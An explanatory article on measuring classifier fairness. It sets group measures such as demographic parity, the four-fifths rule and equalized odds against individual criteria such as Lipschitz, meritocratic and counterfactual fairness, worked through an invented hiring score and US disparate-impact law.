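# Individual fairness and case-specific disparate impact: measuring and auditing a classifier's decisions about single people

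## Classifiers, protected groups and the standard group measures

A classifier is a rule that turns facts about a person into a decision, such as whether to offer an interview or a loan. An auditor can check whether the rule is fair by comparing groups, for example whether women and men pass at the same rate, or by examining a single person's decision. Individual fairness takes the second approach and requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar treatment. Case-specific disparate impact, a working term rather than an established one, is the disadvantage that neutral-looking features tied to race, sex, age or a similar characteristic cause in one person's decision.

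The group measures are simpler, and US employment regulators have used one of them since 1978. They are also what most people have in mind when they call an algorithm biased, so it makes sense to explain them first.

### From features to a decision

The facts that go into a classifier are its features. Many classifiers combine the features into a score and give the person the favourable decision if the score is at or above a threshold, and the unfavourable one otherwise. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) illustrates this with a public data set of 1,000 German loan applicants. One applicant, Alice, is a 22-year-old skilled employee who wants 1,567 Deutschmarks to buy a television. From her features, the paper's classifier computes an 88% probability that she is a good credit risk, which is above the threshold, so the decision is "good".

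X stands for a person's features, G for their group, S for the score and d for the decision, with d = 1 when the decision is favourable. Y is the true outcome that the classifier is meant to predict, such as whether a borrower was a good risk.

Now take an invented employer that screens job applicants with this score:

score = 5 × years of experience + 3 × test result − 8 if the CV shows an employment gap

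An applicant with 60 points or more passes. A gap in the CV lowers the score by as much as 1.6 years of experience would raise it. The employer might have set these weights by hand, or a learning algorithm might have fitted them to records of past hires. The measures work the same way in both cases.

The applicants come from two groups, A and B, with 100 people in each. Group membership is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts discrimination based on it, as with race, sex or age. The employer does not use it to calculate the score, but 50 applicants from A pass and only 30 from B do.

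Employment gaps may partly explain why the groups fare so differently even though the group label is not an input. Gaps appear on the CVs of 20% of A and 60% of B. Of the 80 applicants with a gap, 60 belong to B, so guessing "B" for each of them would be right three times out of four. This makes the gap a proxy, which is a feature that is not itself protected but is statistically tied to a protected attribute. Pessach and Shmueli (2020), in a survey of the field, list proxies among the main causes of unfairness in machine learning, because an algorithm can use them to base decisions on the protected attribute "under the cover of using presumably legitimate attributes".

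Experience might be a second proxy here, since people gain none while they are out of work. A gap would then count against an applicant twice, through the deduction and through the missing years of experience. The example's figures are not enough to tell whether experience is a proxy, and the gap is the only feature known to be tied to the group.

A proxy can still carry real information about how well someone will do the job, which makes proxies hard to deal with. Pessach and Shmueli illustrate this with scores on the SAT, a US college admission test. In their example, a higher score predicts better work within each group, but disadvantaged candidates with about 1,100 points perform as well as privileged ones with 1,400, perhaps because they faced more obstacles before taking the test. An employer that applied one cut-off to everyone would turn away strong disadvantaged candidates and hire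 weaker privileged ones.

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proposed a test for proxies. An outsider, Bob, sees every feature except the protected attribute and tries to guess the attribute from them. Bob's balanced error rate is the average of his error rates in the two groups, so guessing by coin flip gives 0.50. If Bob guesses from the gap alone in the hiring example, he is wrong about 20% of A and 40% of B, and his balanced error rate is 0.30. An employer could exploit the same link by accepting everyone without a gap and nobody with one. It would then accept 80% of A and 40% of B without looking at the group label.

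### Treatment and impact in US law

US law separates two forms of discrimination. In disparate treatment, an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected attribute. Disparate impact, which does not require intent, occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified black applicants at a higher rate and neither had a significant relation to job performance, so the company lost, although the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion,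 sets out the three steps of such a claim under the main federal statute on job discrimination. First, the claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. For the invented employer, disparate impact is the natural charge, because the score ignores the group label. Disparate treatment would apply if someone had added the gap deduction in order to keep B out.

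### Comparing acceptance rates

Demographic parity is the criterion that the rate of favourable decisions is equal across groups. Another common name for it is statistical parity. As a formula:

P(d = 1 | G = B) = P(d = 1 | G = A)

The left side reads "the probability of a favourable decision, given that the person belongs to B". In the hiring example it is 0.30 and the right side is 0.50, so the criterion fails. An auditor can express the size of the failure as a difference or as a ratio:

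parity difference = P(d = 1 | G = B) − P(d = 1 | G = A) = 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20

disparate impact ratio = P(d = 1 | G = B) / P(d = 1 | G = A) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

Under perfect parity, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. Some writers report only the size of the difference, but the sign is worth keeping because it shows which group fares worse.

The ratio and the difference can suggest different levels of disparity. If the employer passed only 5 people from A and 3 from B, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the difference would shrink to −0.02. If it passed all 100 from A and 80 from B, the difference would still be −0.20, but the ratio would rise to 0.80. Readers should know if an auditor has chosen to report only one of these measures.

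The figure of 0.80 matters because of the four-fifths rule. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal laws against job discrimination, adopted guidelines on hiring tests together with three other federal bodies. Under the EEOC's 2024 text of those guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. With 50 passes in group A, group B would need 40 to reach four-fifths, but it has only 30.

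The guidelines allow exceptions to the rule. A smaller gap between groups can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. Any ratio is unreliable when the numbers are small. With 10 applicants in each group, 5 passes against 3 would also give 0.60, but one fewer pass in the first group and one more in the second would bring the ratio to 1. With 100 in each group, the difference of 0.20 is about 2.9 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce.

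The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, and the guidelines leave age and disability to other statutes. Passing or failing it does not determine whether a classifier is lawful. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, strongly objects to using the rule as a general test of fairness outside US employment regulation. Its legal status is now uncertain there too. The Office of Legal Counsel calls the guidelines unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

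Computer scientists took up the 0.8 line all the same. Feldman and colleagues adopted it as their formal definition of disparate impact, and with it they could connect acceptance rates to Bob's guessing game. Let β be the share of the disadvantaged group that gets the favourable decision. At a ratio of exactly 0.8, the other group's rate is β / 0.8. Suppose Bob guesses "A" for everyone who passes and "B" for everyone who fails. He errs on the share β of group B and on the share 1 − β / 0.8 of group A, and the average of those two is

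1/2 − β/8

A ratio below 0.8 gives Bob a lower error. Conversely, if someone can guess the group this well from the features, some decision rule based on those features has a ratio of 0.8 or less. In the hiring example, β is 0.30, so the error threshold is 0.4625. Guessing from the decisions alone, Bob is wrong about 50% of A and 30% of B, for an average error of 0.40. This is below the threshold, as expected with a ratio of 0.60.

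Deleting the group label from the inputs guarantees an auditor nothing if the other features still reveal the group. Feldman and colleagues point out that their test is weak when β is tiny, because the threshold is then close to 0.50. For a job that takes 1% of B's applicants, the threshold is 0.49875, and no realistic amount of data will distinguish that from chance. They add that a company could deliberately lower β by interviewing many people from the protected group and hiring few of them.

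### Holding other factors constant

A raw comparison of acceptance rates leaves out everything else that differs between the groups. Conditional demographic parity deals with this by comparing only people who match on some set of legitimate factors, L:

P(d = 1 | L = l, G = B) = P(d = 1 | L = l, G = A) for every value l

The textbook case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, which the Fairlearn documentation describes. Across the university, men were more likely than women to be admitted. The pattern disappeared when departments were examined separately. Of 85 departments, four showed a bias against women and six showed a bias against men. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

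Whether conditional parity holds depends on what goes into L, as the hiring example shows. Suppose the employer argues that a gap is a legitimate concern, so the fair comparison is between people with the same gap status. Among people without a gap, 48 of 80 could pass in A and 24 of 40 in B, which is 60% in both groups. Among people with a gap, 2 of 20 could pass in A and 6 of 60 in B, which is 10% in both. The totals are still 50 passes in A and 30 in B. Conditional parity would hold exactly, and B's whole shortfall would arise because more of its members have gaps.

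Suppose instead that the auditor counts only experience and the test result as legitimate, and looks at everyone with 8 years of experience and a test result of 8. These people score 64 and pass if they have no gap, and score 56 and fail if they have one. If gaps are as common among them as in their groups overall, 80% of the A members and 40% of the B members pass. That gives a ratio of 0.50, which is worse than the raw figure.

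So the same classifier can pass or fail on the same applicants, depending on what L contains, and an auditor can't determine from the arithmetic which result to report. Someone has to decide whether it is fair to hold a gap against an applicant. If L contains all three of the employer's features, conditional parity must hold, because people with identical features get identical scores whatever their group, so the check can't find a disparity. Each added factor also splits the applicants into smaller cells, and an auditor who tests dozens of small cells will find some that fail by chance.

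### Comparing errors

None of the measures so far uses Y, the true outcome. That is an odd omission if the groups really do differ in how many of their members would do the job well. Pessach and Shmueli note that in such a situation even a perfectly accurate classifier fails demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced a criterion, equalized odds, that a perfect classifier always meets. It has two parts:

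P(d = 1 | Y = 1, G = B) = P(d = 1 | Y = 1, G = A)

P(d = 1 | Y = 0, G = B) = P(d = 1 | Y = 0, G = A)

The first line requires equal true positive rates, meaning that the same share of people who would do the job well passes in each group. The second requires the same for people who would not do the job well, so that false positive rates are equal too. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that keeps only the first line, and it suits cases where the main worry is turning away good candidates.

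Equalized odds also blocks a trick that demographic parity permits. The Fairlearn documentation quotes an example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in which a company satisfies demographic parity by hiring from two groups at the same rate, but selects carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The second group's hires will do worse on average, and the company can then use their poor record against that group.

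Whether equalized odds holds for the invented employer depends on facts that the employer does not have. Suppose 50 people in A and 30 in B would do the job well, and the score picks out exactly those people. Both true positive rates are then 1 and both false positive rates are 0, so equalized odds holds, while the disparate impact ratio is still 0.60. Now suppose that 50 people in each group would do the job well, including 40 of the 50 who passed in A and 24 of the 30 who passed in B. The true positive rates are then 0.80 for A and 0.48 for B, and the false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.12, so both parts of the criterion fail. The employer cannot calculate these rates from its own records, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have done in the job.

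Even where records of Y exist, they may be skewed. If Y is a supervisor's rating and supervisors mark B's members down, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still reproduce the supervisors' bias. More generally, Pessach and Shmueli note that equalized odds relies on the recorded outcomes of both groups being unbiased. The measure can still reveal disparities that a check on overall accuracy misses. Their example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. It was about equally accurate for black and white defendants, yet it wrongly predicted future crimes for black defendants at twice the rate for white ones.

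Verma and Rubin's loan classifier shows how the measures can give conflicting results on real data. The data set contains no single women, so they compared married and divorced applicants of each sex.

| What Verma and Rubin compared | Men | Women | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of "good" decisions (demographic parity) | 0.81 | 0.75 | fails |
| The same rate, for like credit amount, credit history, employment and age (conditional parity) | 0.46 | 0.49 | holds |
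| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | 0.86 | 0.86 | holds |
| False positive rate | 0.70 | 0.55 | fails, and equalized odds with it |

The false positive rate was higher for men, meaning that men who were bad risks got a "good" decision more often than women who were bad risks. Demographic parity fails while equal opportunity holds because a larger share of the men than of the women in the data were good risks. The verdicts also depend on how much difference an auditor will tolerate. Verma and Rubin accepted the difference between 0.46 and 0.49 as minor but failed the classifier on the difference between 0.81 and 0.75, although the disparate impact ratio for the second pair is 0.93, well above the four-fifths threshold.

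### Three applicants

Three of the 200 people who applied to the invented employer are Dana, Erin and Frank.

| Applicant | Group | Years of experience | Test result | Employment gap | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | B | 8 | 8 | yes | 40 + 24 − 8 = 56 | rejected |
| Erin | B | 5 | 7 | yes | 25 + 21 − 8 = 38 | rejected |
| Frank | A | 8 | 8 | no | 40 + 24 = 64 | accepted |

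Dana and Frank have the same experience and the same test result, while Erin has less experience and a lower test result. But Dana and Erin count equally in the overall acceptance rates for the two groups, and in the ratio of 0.60, because each is one of the 70 people from B whom the employer turned down. To reach parity while still passing 50 people from A, the employer would have to pass 20 more from B, and it could choose any 20 of the 70, whether or not they included Dana or Erin.

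An auditor can therefore correctly report that B's members pass at three-fifths of A's rate without knowing whether either Dana or Erin was wronged.

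## Deciding what counts as disparate impact in a single case

An auditor deciding whether the employer wronged Dana needs a standard that applies to one person, which the usual meanings of disparate impact don't provide. The legal doctrine concerns a practice's effect on a group, and the ratio that Feldman and colleagues use in its place describes a whole data set. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticizes this shortcut, pointing out that a legal finding requires a multistage test on the facts of the case, including which population is the right comparison. Even this test starts from statistics about a group.

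"Case-specific disparate impact" has no settled definition, and the working one covers only disadvantage from neutral-looking features tied to a protected attribute. A deduction for belonging to group B would not count, because it is not neutral on its face and would be disparate treatment. The employment gap does count, because it is a proxy for the group. The feature must also leave the particular person worse off. The gap deduction takes 8 points from Dana, lowering her score from 64 to 56, so she fails instead of passing. Erin loses the same 8 points, but she would fail with 46 even without the deduction, so it lowers her score without changing her outcome.

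The definition doesn't settle whether the disadvantage is justified, since gaps might predict poor work, or why Dana has a gap. Twenty applicants from A also have a gap and lose the same 8 points, and it would be odd to call their loss discrimination against B. So an auditor must either reserve the term for members of the disadvantaged group or explain how group and gap are connected in the individual case.

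### Injuries without known victims

Noah Zatz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in *Disparate Impact and the Unity of Equality Law* (2016) that all the main claims in US employment discrimination law concern one injury, which is suffering harm at work because of one's race, sex or other protected status. He calls this status causation. It is internal when the employer takes the status into account. It is external when the status affects something else, such as whether a person finished school, and the employer then acts on that.

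On this view, a disparity between groups is a sum of injuries to individuals. Zatz works through the figures from *Griggs*, the 1971 case about an employer that required a high-school degree. In the 1960s, 12% of African Americans in the relevant population had a high-school degree, against 34% of whites. Suppose that without segregation both rates would have been 34%. Then of every 100 African Americans, 22 lacked a degree because of their race, and another 66 would have lacked one anyway. The employer turned away all 88, and no one can tell from the statistics which of them were among the 22.

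Zatz compares this with research on a toxin. If people exposed to it get cancer more often than similar people who were not exposed, the toxin caused some of the cancers in the exposed group. But doctors can't say which patients would have stayed healthy without the toxin, since some people get cancer without any exposure.

The same subtraction works for the invented employer, where 60 of B's 100 applicants have an employment gap. At A's rate only 20 would, so on Zatz's reasoning 40 of the 60 gaps exist because of group membership. We can't tell from these figures whether Dana's gap is one of the 40. The 40 is also a net figure, so if belonging to B spared some people a gap they would have had in A, more than 40 others must have one because of their group.

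A correlation between group and gap doesn't prove that one causes the other. Zatz replies that reverse causation hardly arises with race or sex, because finishing high school does not change a person's race. A common cause is harder to rule out. For example, parents' race affects both a child's race and the wealth the child inherits. Zatz would still count a disadvantage that descends from slavery and segregation as harm "because of" the person's own race. Someone who reads "because" more narrowly would reject that step and so accept fewer individual injuries from the same statistics.

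Zatz's account explains why courts look at specific practices. In one of his examples, an employer dismisses 600 women and 400 men from a job category that was evenly split between the sexes. It dismisses 250 women and 250 men for low seniority, and 350 women and 150 men for poor attendance. The attendance rule produces the whole disparity, so that is where to look for women who lost their jobs because of their sex, even though nobody can yet say which of the 350 they are.

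Treating disparate impact as an injury to individuals also makes sense of *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which puzzled many civil rights lawyers. A written promotion test screened out black candidates disproportionately, but the employer then promoted a larger share of the black candidates who passed than of the white candidates who passed, and black employees were over-represented among the promotions. The Supreme Court still let the candidates who had failed the test sue. On this view, promoting other people does not undo the injury to those who failed.

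Zatz adds that a court that could identify the injured job-seekers one by one should not need group statistics. He thinks this is unrealistic for something like a missing degree, because too many causes contribute to it. It is more realistic with a classifier. To show injury, group membership must have caused the gap, and the gap must have caused the rejection. Anyone who knows the scoring rule can calculate whether the gap caused the rejection. It did for Dana but not for Erin, unless Erin's gap also deprived her of about three years of experience. Showing that group membership caused the gap is as hard as it was in *Griggs*.

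The working definition requires the second link to hold in the individual case but only a statistical association for the first. This makes it weaker than Zatz's concept of injury and much easier to check.

An auditor can ask at least four different questions about one decision. The questions rest on different assumptions and can have different answers for the same person.

### Did similar people fare differently?

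The best-known formal answer comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They consider classifiers that may use chance, so that each person gets a probability of each outcome. Let M(x) stand for the probabilities that person x gets, and let dist(x, y) be a similarity metric, a function that says how far apart x and y are for the task at hand. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

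D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ dist(x, y)

D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. One choice for D is the total variation distance, which is the difference between the two people's chances of passing when the only outcomes are pass and fail. The requirement is called a Lipschitz condition, and it limits how much the treatment of two people may differ relative to how different the people are.

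The employer's rule involves no chance. Dana passes with probability 0 and Frank with probability 1, so D is 1, the largest possible total variation distance. If the metric counts only experience and test results, dist(Dana, Frank) is 0 and the condition fails badly. If the metric runs from 0 to 1 and puts a person with a gap at distance 1 from a person without one, the condition holds for this pair. The verdict depends on who sets the metric and how.

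Any strict cut-off is hard to reconcile with this condition. Applicants with scores of 59 and 60 get opposite results, so D is 1 for them too, although few people would call them complete opposites. This is why Dwork and colleagues allow decisions to involve chance. Suppose the employer passed people at random, with a probability that rose steadily from 0 at a score of 40 to 1 at a score of 80. Dana's chance would be 0.40 and Frank's 0.60, so D would be 0.20. The condition could then be met if the metric set a modest distance between Dana and Frank, but not if it set the distance at zero.

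Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter choice of D, the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's chances of any outcome. For chances of 0.40 and 0.60, the largest ratio is 1.5, and its logarithm is about 0.41. Under the employer's actual rule, the ratio is infinite because Dana has no chance, so no finite distance between her and Frank could justify the difference.

A classifier that gives everyone the same chance satisfies the condition, even if it is useless for choosing employees. So Dwork and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition, where the loss reflects what the decision-maker wants.

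A related idea, envy-freeness, needs no metric. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (De Raaij, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes, describes a classifier as envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's chances to their own. This works for something like online advertising, where people want different things. But every applicant to the invented employer wants to pass, so envy-freeness would require giving them all equal chances, and Erin would have as good a complaint as Dana.

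### Was a less qualified person preferred?

Similarity has no direction, while people who complain about a hiring decision often have one in mind: someone worse got the job. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, turned this into a criterion for algorithms that learn about applicants as they choose among them. The algorithm must never favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is still uncertain how good each of them is. The usual name is meritocratic fairness. If q(x) is the true quality of person x, then

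if q(x) > q(y), then P(d = 1 for x) ≥ P(d = 1 for y)

Uncertainty makes this criterion hard to meet. The algorithms in a follow-up paper, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), favor one person over another only when it is certain that the first is better. An employer that suspects people with gaps do worse would have to give them the same chance as others until it had proof. The criterion also does not refer to groups, so Dana could use it to challenge a decision that favored another member of B.

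Suppose that experience and the test result determine quality and the gap is irrelevant. An applicant with 8 years of experience, a test result of 7 and no gap would score 61 and pass. Dana has the same experience and a better test result but fails. If such an applicant is among the 200, the employer has violated meritocratic fairness. But if a gap predicts poorer work, the other applicant may be better and Dana has no complaint of this kind.

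Dana's comparison with Frank is less clear, because the two are equally qualified on these assumptions and the formula above doesn't cover ties. *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection* (Kearns, Roth and Wu, 2017) defines three versions of the criterion. The weakest, ex-ante fairness, averages each person's chance of selection over who happens to apply and any randomness in the selection. Ex-interim fairness takes the applicants as fixed and averages only over the randomness in the selection. The strictest, ex-post fairness, applies to the actual result and allows a person to be selected only if everyone better is selected too. A tie can't violate ex-ante or ex-post fairness as the paper defines them, but it can violate ex-interim fairness, which allows Frank a higher chance than Dana only if he is strictly better.

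Kearns and colleagues also measure a person's quality by rank within their own population. Their example is a university department comparing job candidates from subfields with different publication habits. This measure could help Dana in the hiring example. Thirty members of B scored above her, so she is at best 31st of 100 in her group, while Frank is somewhere in the top 50 of his. If Dana is 31st and Frank is 45th, she is the better candidate by this measure, and selecting him over her violates even the strictest version.

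When the selector must estimate the true ranks from a limited pool, ex-post fairness is impossible to guarantee in general, and the selector can achieve exact ex-interim fairness only by choosing completely at random. Kearns and colleagues get useful results only by relaxing the criterion. A rule can therefore occasionally favor a worse candidate simply because the employer's information is imperfect, so one such case gives an auditor only weak evidence of any other problem.

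### Does the outcome change when a feature changes?

An auditor with access to the classifier can change Dana's record and score it again, without looking for another applicant at all. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, makes this the basis of an audit, and it is the closest published idea to the working definition. The auditor divides the features into a merit set, which a fair scorer may use, and a set P of protected attributes and their proxies, which should not drive the result. Resetting the features in P to the values of the advantaged group gives an altered record x′. The counterfactual shift is

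Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

where s is the score. A negative shift means that the features in P lowered it. With a threshold τ, there is a decision flip if

s(x) < τ ≤ s(x′) or s(x′) < τ ≤ s(x)

In the first of these cases the person fails but would have passed, which Barach calls a harmed decision.

Dana's result depends on what the auditor puts in P. If P contains only the group label, changing it from B to A leaves her score at 56, because the employer never uses the label. The shift is 0 and the decision doesn't flip. If P contains only the gap, she scores 64 without the deduction, so the shift is −8 and her rejection becomes a pass.

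The first result means the classifier did not treat Dana differently for belonging to B. The second means a neutral-looking feature tied to B caused her to fail. Together they distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact in a single case. They do not rule out that somebody chose the gap deduction to keep members of B out, because rescoring cannot reveal a motive.

An auditor who changes the label and the gap in one step can no longer make this distinction. In Barach's experiments, the audited models used sex, race or an indicator for age over 40 as direct inputs, and he reset those features. He classed education and weekly hours as merit, although both correlate with the protected attributes. The flips he found in those models are therefore closer to disparate treatment, and much of what the working definition covers was classed as merit. Barach calls a large shift a reason for human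 review, not a legal finding.

This approach is attractive mainly because it needs neither a similarity metric nor a causal model, but it does need a defensible list of proxies. It can also produce unrealistic records, such as one with no employment gap that still lacks the experience the person would have gained during it. *FlipTest* (2019) addresses this problem by using optimal transport, a mathematical technique, to match each member of one group with a realistic counterpart in the other. An auditor then looks at the people whose counterparts got the opposite decision. A counterpart may differ from the original person in many features, so a different decision does not by itself show which feature was responsible.

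### Would the outcome differ if the person belonged to another group?

Changing the label on Dana's record leaves everything else about her as it is. But if she had belonged to A all along, her working life might have gone differently, and she might have no gap. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that a decision would be the same in that other world. For a member of B the criterion is

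P(d = 1 under G ← B | X = x, G = B) = P(d = 1 under G ← A | X = x, G = B)

The arrow means that we set the group to the given value and let everything the group influences change accordingly. Both sides concern the same person, who has features x and belongs to group B. The left side is her actual chance of passing, and the right side is the chance she would have had if she had belonged to group A. We calculate the right side with a causal model, a set of equations describing how some variables affect others.

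Kusner and colleagues stress that the criterion applies to individuals, so the protected attribute should not cause the decision in any single instance. This is close to a formal version of Zatz's injury, including both links. For Dana, the result depends on the causal model. If the model implies that she would have had no gap in group A, she would have passed, and the decision is unfair to her. If it implies that her gap has nothing to do with her group, she would also have failed in group A, with the same gap and the same 56 points.

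Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that causal models with different equations can predict the same result for every possible experiment and still give different answers about what would have happened to one person, so data alone can't decide between the models. They still think that fairness to individuals requires such answers. Because the answer depends on the model, an auditor who reports one should report both.

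### How many people it takes to prove unfairness

*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) proposes deciding whether a fairness criterion is individual by looking at the evidence that a complainant could produce. The paper starts with a student whom a university rejects and who later graduates with distinction elsewhere, which shows that the university made a mistake. The student's complaint of unfairness becomes much more convincing if the student can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades and test scores.

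Their first requirement is therefore that fairness involves comparison. They treat a fairness criterion as a function N that takes a population and a decision rule and returns 0 for "fair" or 1 for "unfair". It must meet two conditions:

- If everyone in the population has identical features, N returns 0, because there is nobody different to compare with.
- If two rules make the same decisions for everyone in the population, N returns the same verdict for both.

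Accuracy fails the first condition because a decision about a single person can be wrong. Group and individual fairness criteria should meet both conditions.

The second requirement, the k-finite evidence property, is meant to separate individual criteria from group ones. A criterion N has this property if every population on which a rule is unfair under N contains an evidence set of at most k people. A set K is an evidence set if every rule that makes the same decisions about K is also unfair under N, on every population that includes K. Once the complainant has produced K, nothing the employer adds about other applicants can change the verdict. An evidence set needs at least two people because of the first condition above.

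Two people are always enough to show a violation of the Lipschitz condition, because the inequality has to hold for every pair. If the metric gives Dana and Frank a distance of 0, they form an evidence set, whether the employer had 200 applicants or 200,000.

Demographic parity, by contrast, has no bound k. In the hiring example, 50 of 100 people pass in A and 30 of 100 in B, so the criterion fails. If 40 more people from B apply and all score above 60, B's rate becomes 70 out of 140, which equals A's 50%, and demographic parity holds. The decisions about the original 200 applicants have not changed, so neither the full list of 200 nor any part of it is an evidence set. The same is possible with a population of any size. In *Teal*, too, favourable decisions about other people evened out the totals but did not change the outcome for those who had failed the test.

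Ben-David and colleagues also invent a criterion to show that k can be larger than 2. It requires the set of accepted people to be convex, so anyone whose features are a weighted average of accepted people's features should be accepted too. It suits cases where more of each feature is always better, or always worse. By Carathéodory's theorem, n + 2 people are always enough to prove a violation with n features, so five are enough for the employer's three features. This employer can't violate the criterion, because its score is a weighted sum and any weighted average of people with at least 60 points also has at least 60. The criterion wouldn't help Dana, because it treats the gap as a legitimate feature like any other.

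According to Ben-David and colleagues, two people are enough to prove a violation of meritocratic fairness, but this depends on how one defines quality. If the order of merit is fixed in advance, a better person who failed and a worse one who passed are proof of a violation, no matter who else applies. If quality is a person's rank within their own group, as Kearns and colleagues define it, the same pair may stop being proof when more people apply. For example, Dana, who is 31st in group B, outranks Frank, who is 45th in group A. If 40 stronger applicants join B, Dana falls to 71st of 140, just below the middle of her group, and Frank becomes the better candidate.

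### Who was mistreated

Evidence of unfairness is of limited use if it doesn't show who was mistreated. The Lipschitz condition doesn't show this because it treats Dana and Frank symmetrically, so the employer could satisfy it for the two of them by rejecting Frank. Ben-David and colleagues therefore add that an individual criterion should identify the mistreated people in every evidence set. These people can't make up the whole set, since someone in it must have been treated better. Adding the assumption that everyone prefers a pass to a fail is enough for the Lipschitz condition to identify Dana as the mistreated one.

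Identifying who was mistreated also matters when measuring unfairness to groups. Suppose the only evidence set is Dana and Frank, one from group A and one from group B, and only the person from B was mistreated. Counting how often each group appears in the evidence gives one for each, so the classifier looks equally unfair to both. Counting only mistreated people gives zero for A and one for B. Ben-David and colleagues prove in this way that a score built on individual unfairness can reveal discrimination against a group only if the underlying criterion identifies who was mistreated.

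The table gives their verdicts on six criteria, then the results of the same tests for the two counterfactual criteria, which they leave out.

| Criterion | Evidence that always suffices | Uses true outcomes | Says who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition | 2 people | no | no |
| Meritocratic fairness | 2 people, if the order of merit is fixed | yes | yes |
| Convexity | 5 people with three features | no | yes |
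| Demographic parity | no bounded set | no | no |
| Equalized odds | no bounded set | yes | no |
| Equal opportunity | no bounded set | yes | yes |
| Decision flip | 1 person and an altered record | no | only for a harmed decision |
| Counterfactual fairness | 1 person and a counterpart from a causal model | no | no |

The framework's inventors acknowledge that a criterion can have evidence sets and still be unsuitable for a given problem. A Lipschitz condition, for example, has two-person evidence even when its metric is poorly chosen.

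### Do counterfactual criteria fit?

Taken literally, the two counterfactual criteria fail the first requirement. If Dana is the only applicant, there is nobody to compare her with, so N has to return "fair". But the decision about her still flips when the auditor removes the gap, and a causal model may still imply that she would have passed as a member of A. The criteria also fail the second requirement. A rule that rejects everybody should get the same verdict as the employer's rule, because both reject Dana, but only the employer's rule would have passed her without the gap.

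They can be included if the altered record counts as a second person. Dana and her altered self then form an evidence set of two, and adding other applicants leaves it intact. It is partly luck that this second person exists among the applicants: without the gap, Dana's record has exactly Frank's features. If a causal model implied that she would also have had 10 years of experience in A, there might be no such applicant among the 200. Similarly, one of Ben-David and colleagues' measures of individual harm accepts evidence from outside the actual population. They warn that it may be too cautious, because the evidence can include "hypothetical" individuals.

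Counterfactual fairness depends on a causal model as well as on the population and the rule, so the model also has to stay fixed as other applicants come and go. The model may give several possible counterparts for Dana in A. With a strict cut-off, a single counterpart who passes violates the criterion if the model gives that counterpart a nonzero probability, because Dana's actual chance of passing is 0 and the criterion requires her chance in A to be 0 too.

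It seems better to make these adjustments than to conclude that the counterfactual criteria are not about fairness. If an employer's rule is to reject every member of B, and the only applicants are members of B with identical features, the rule is fair by the first condition. It would hardly be fair under US law. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), which Zatz discusses, the Supreme Court's test was whether a person's treatment would have been different but for their sex, and that does not require a second applicant.

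An auditor who has only a list of past applicants and decisions can use a metric or an order of merit to look for pairs like Dana and Frank. To find out what would have happened to Dana without her gap, the auditor usually needs the scoring rule itself, or permission to submit altered records to it.

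## Comparing group measures with individual ones

An employer that learns its disparate impact ratio is 0.60 can pass more people from B until the totals match, but this can be unfair to Dana. It can instead remove the part of the score that caused Dana to fail, though the ratio can then remain below four-fifths.

### Equal rates by lottery

The quickest way to equalize acceptance rates is to pass 20 of B's 70 rejected applicants, chosen at random. Each group then has 50 passes, and the ratio of their acceptance rates is 1. Dana's chance of passing is 20 in 70, or about 0.29. Frank has the same experience and test result as Dana but is certain to pass, so their chances still differ by about 0.71. If the metric puts the two at distance 0, the Lipschitz condition requires their chances to be equal.

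The lottery also gives people new grounds for complaint. Erin has the same chance as Dana despite a weaker record, and there is a 21% chance that the employer draws Erin and not Dana. An applicant from A with the same record as Dana has no chance, because the draw is open only to B. Changing the label on Dana's record from B to A made no difference to her result under the original rule, but under the lottery it would lower her chance from 29% to 0%.

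The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a version of individual fairness that concerns this change. It requires the same or nearly the same prediction for a person and a copy who differs only in the protected attribute. By that standard, the employer was fair to individuals when its ratio was 0.60 and became unfair to them when it raised the ratio to 1.

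Equal rates can also hide poor selection in one group, even without bad intent. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while the majority's go into finance. An organization that doesn't know this and recruits from economics misses the minority's most talented students, even if it takes equal shares of both groups.

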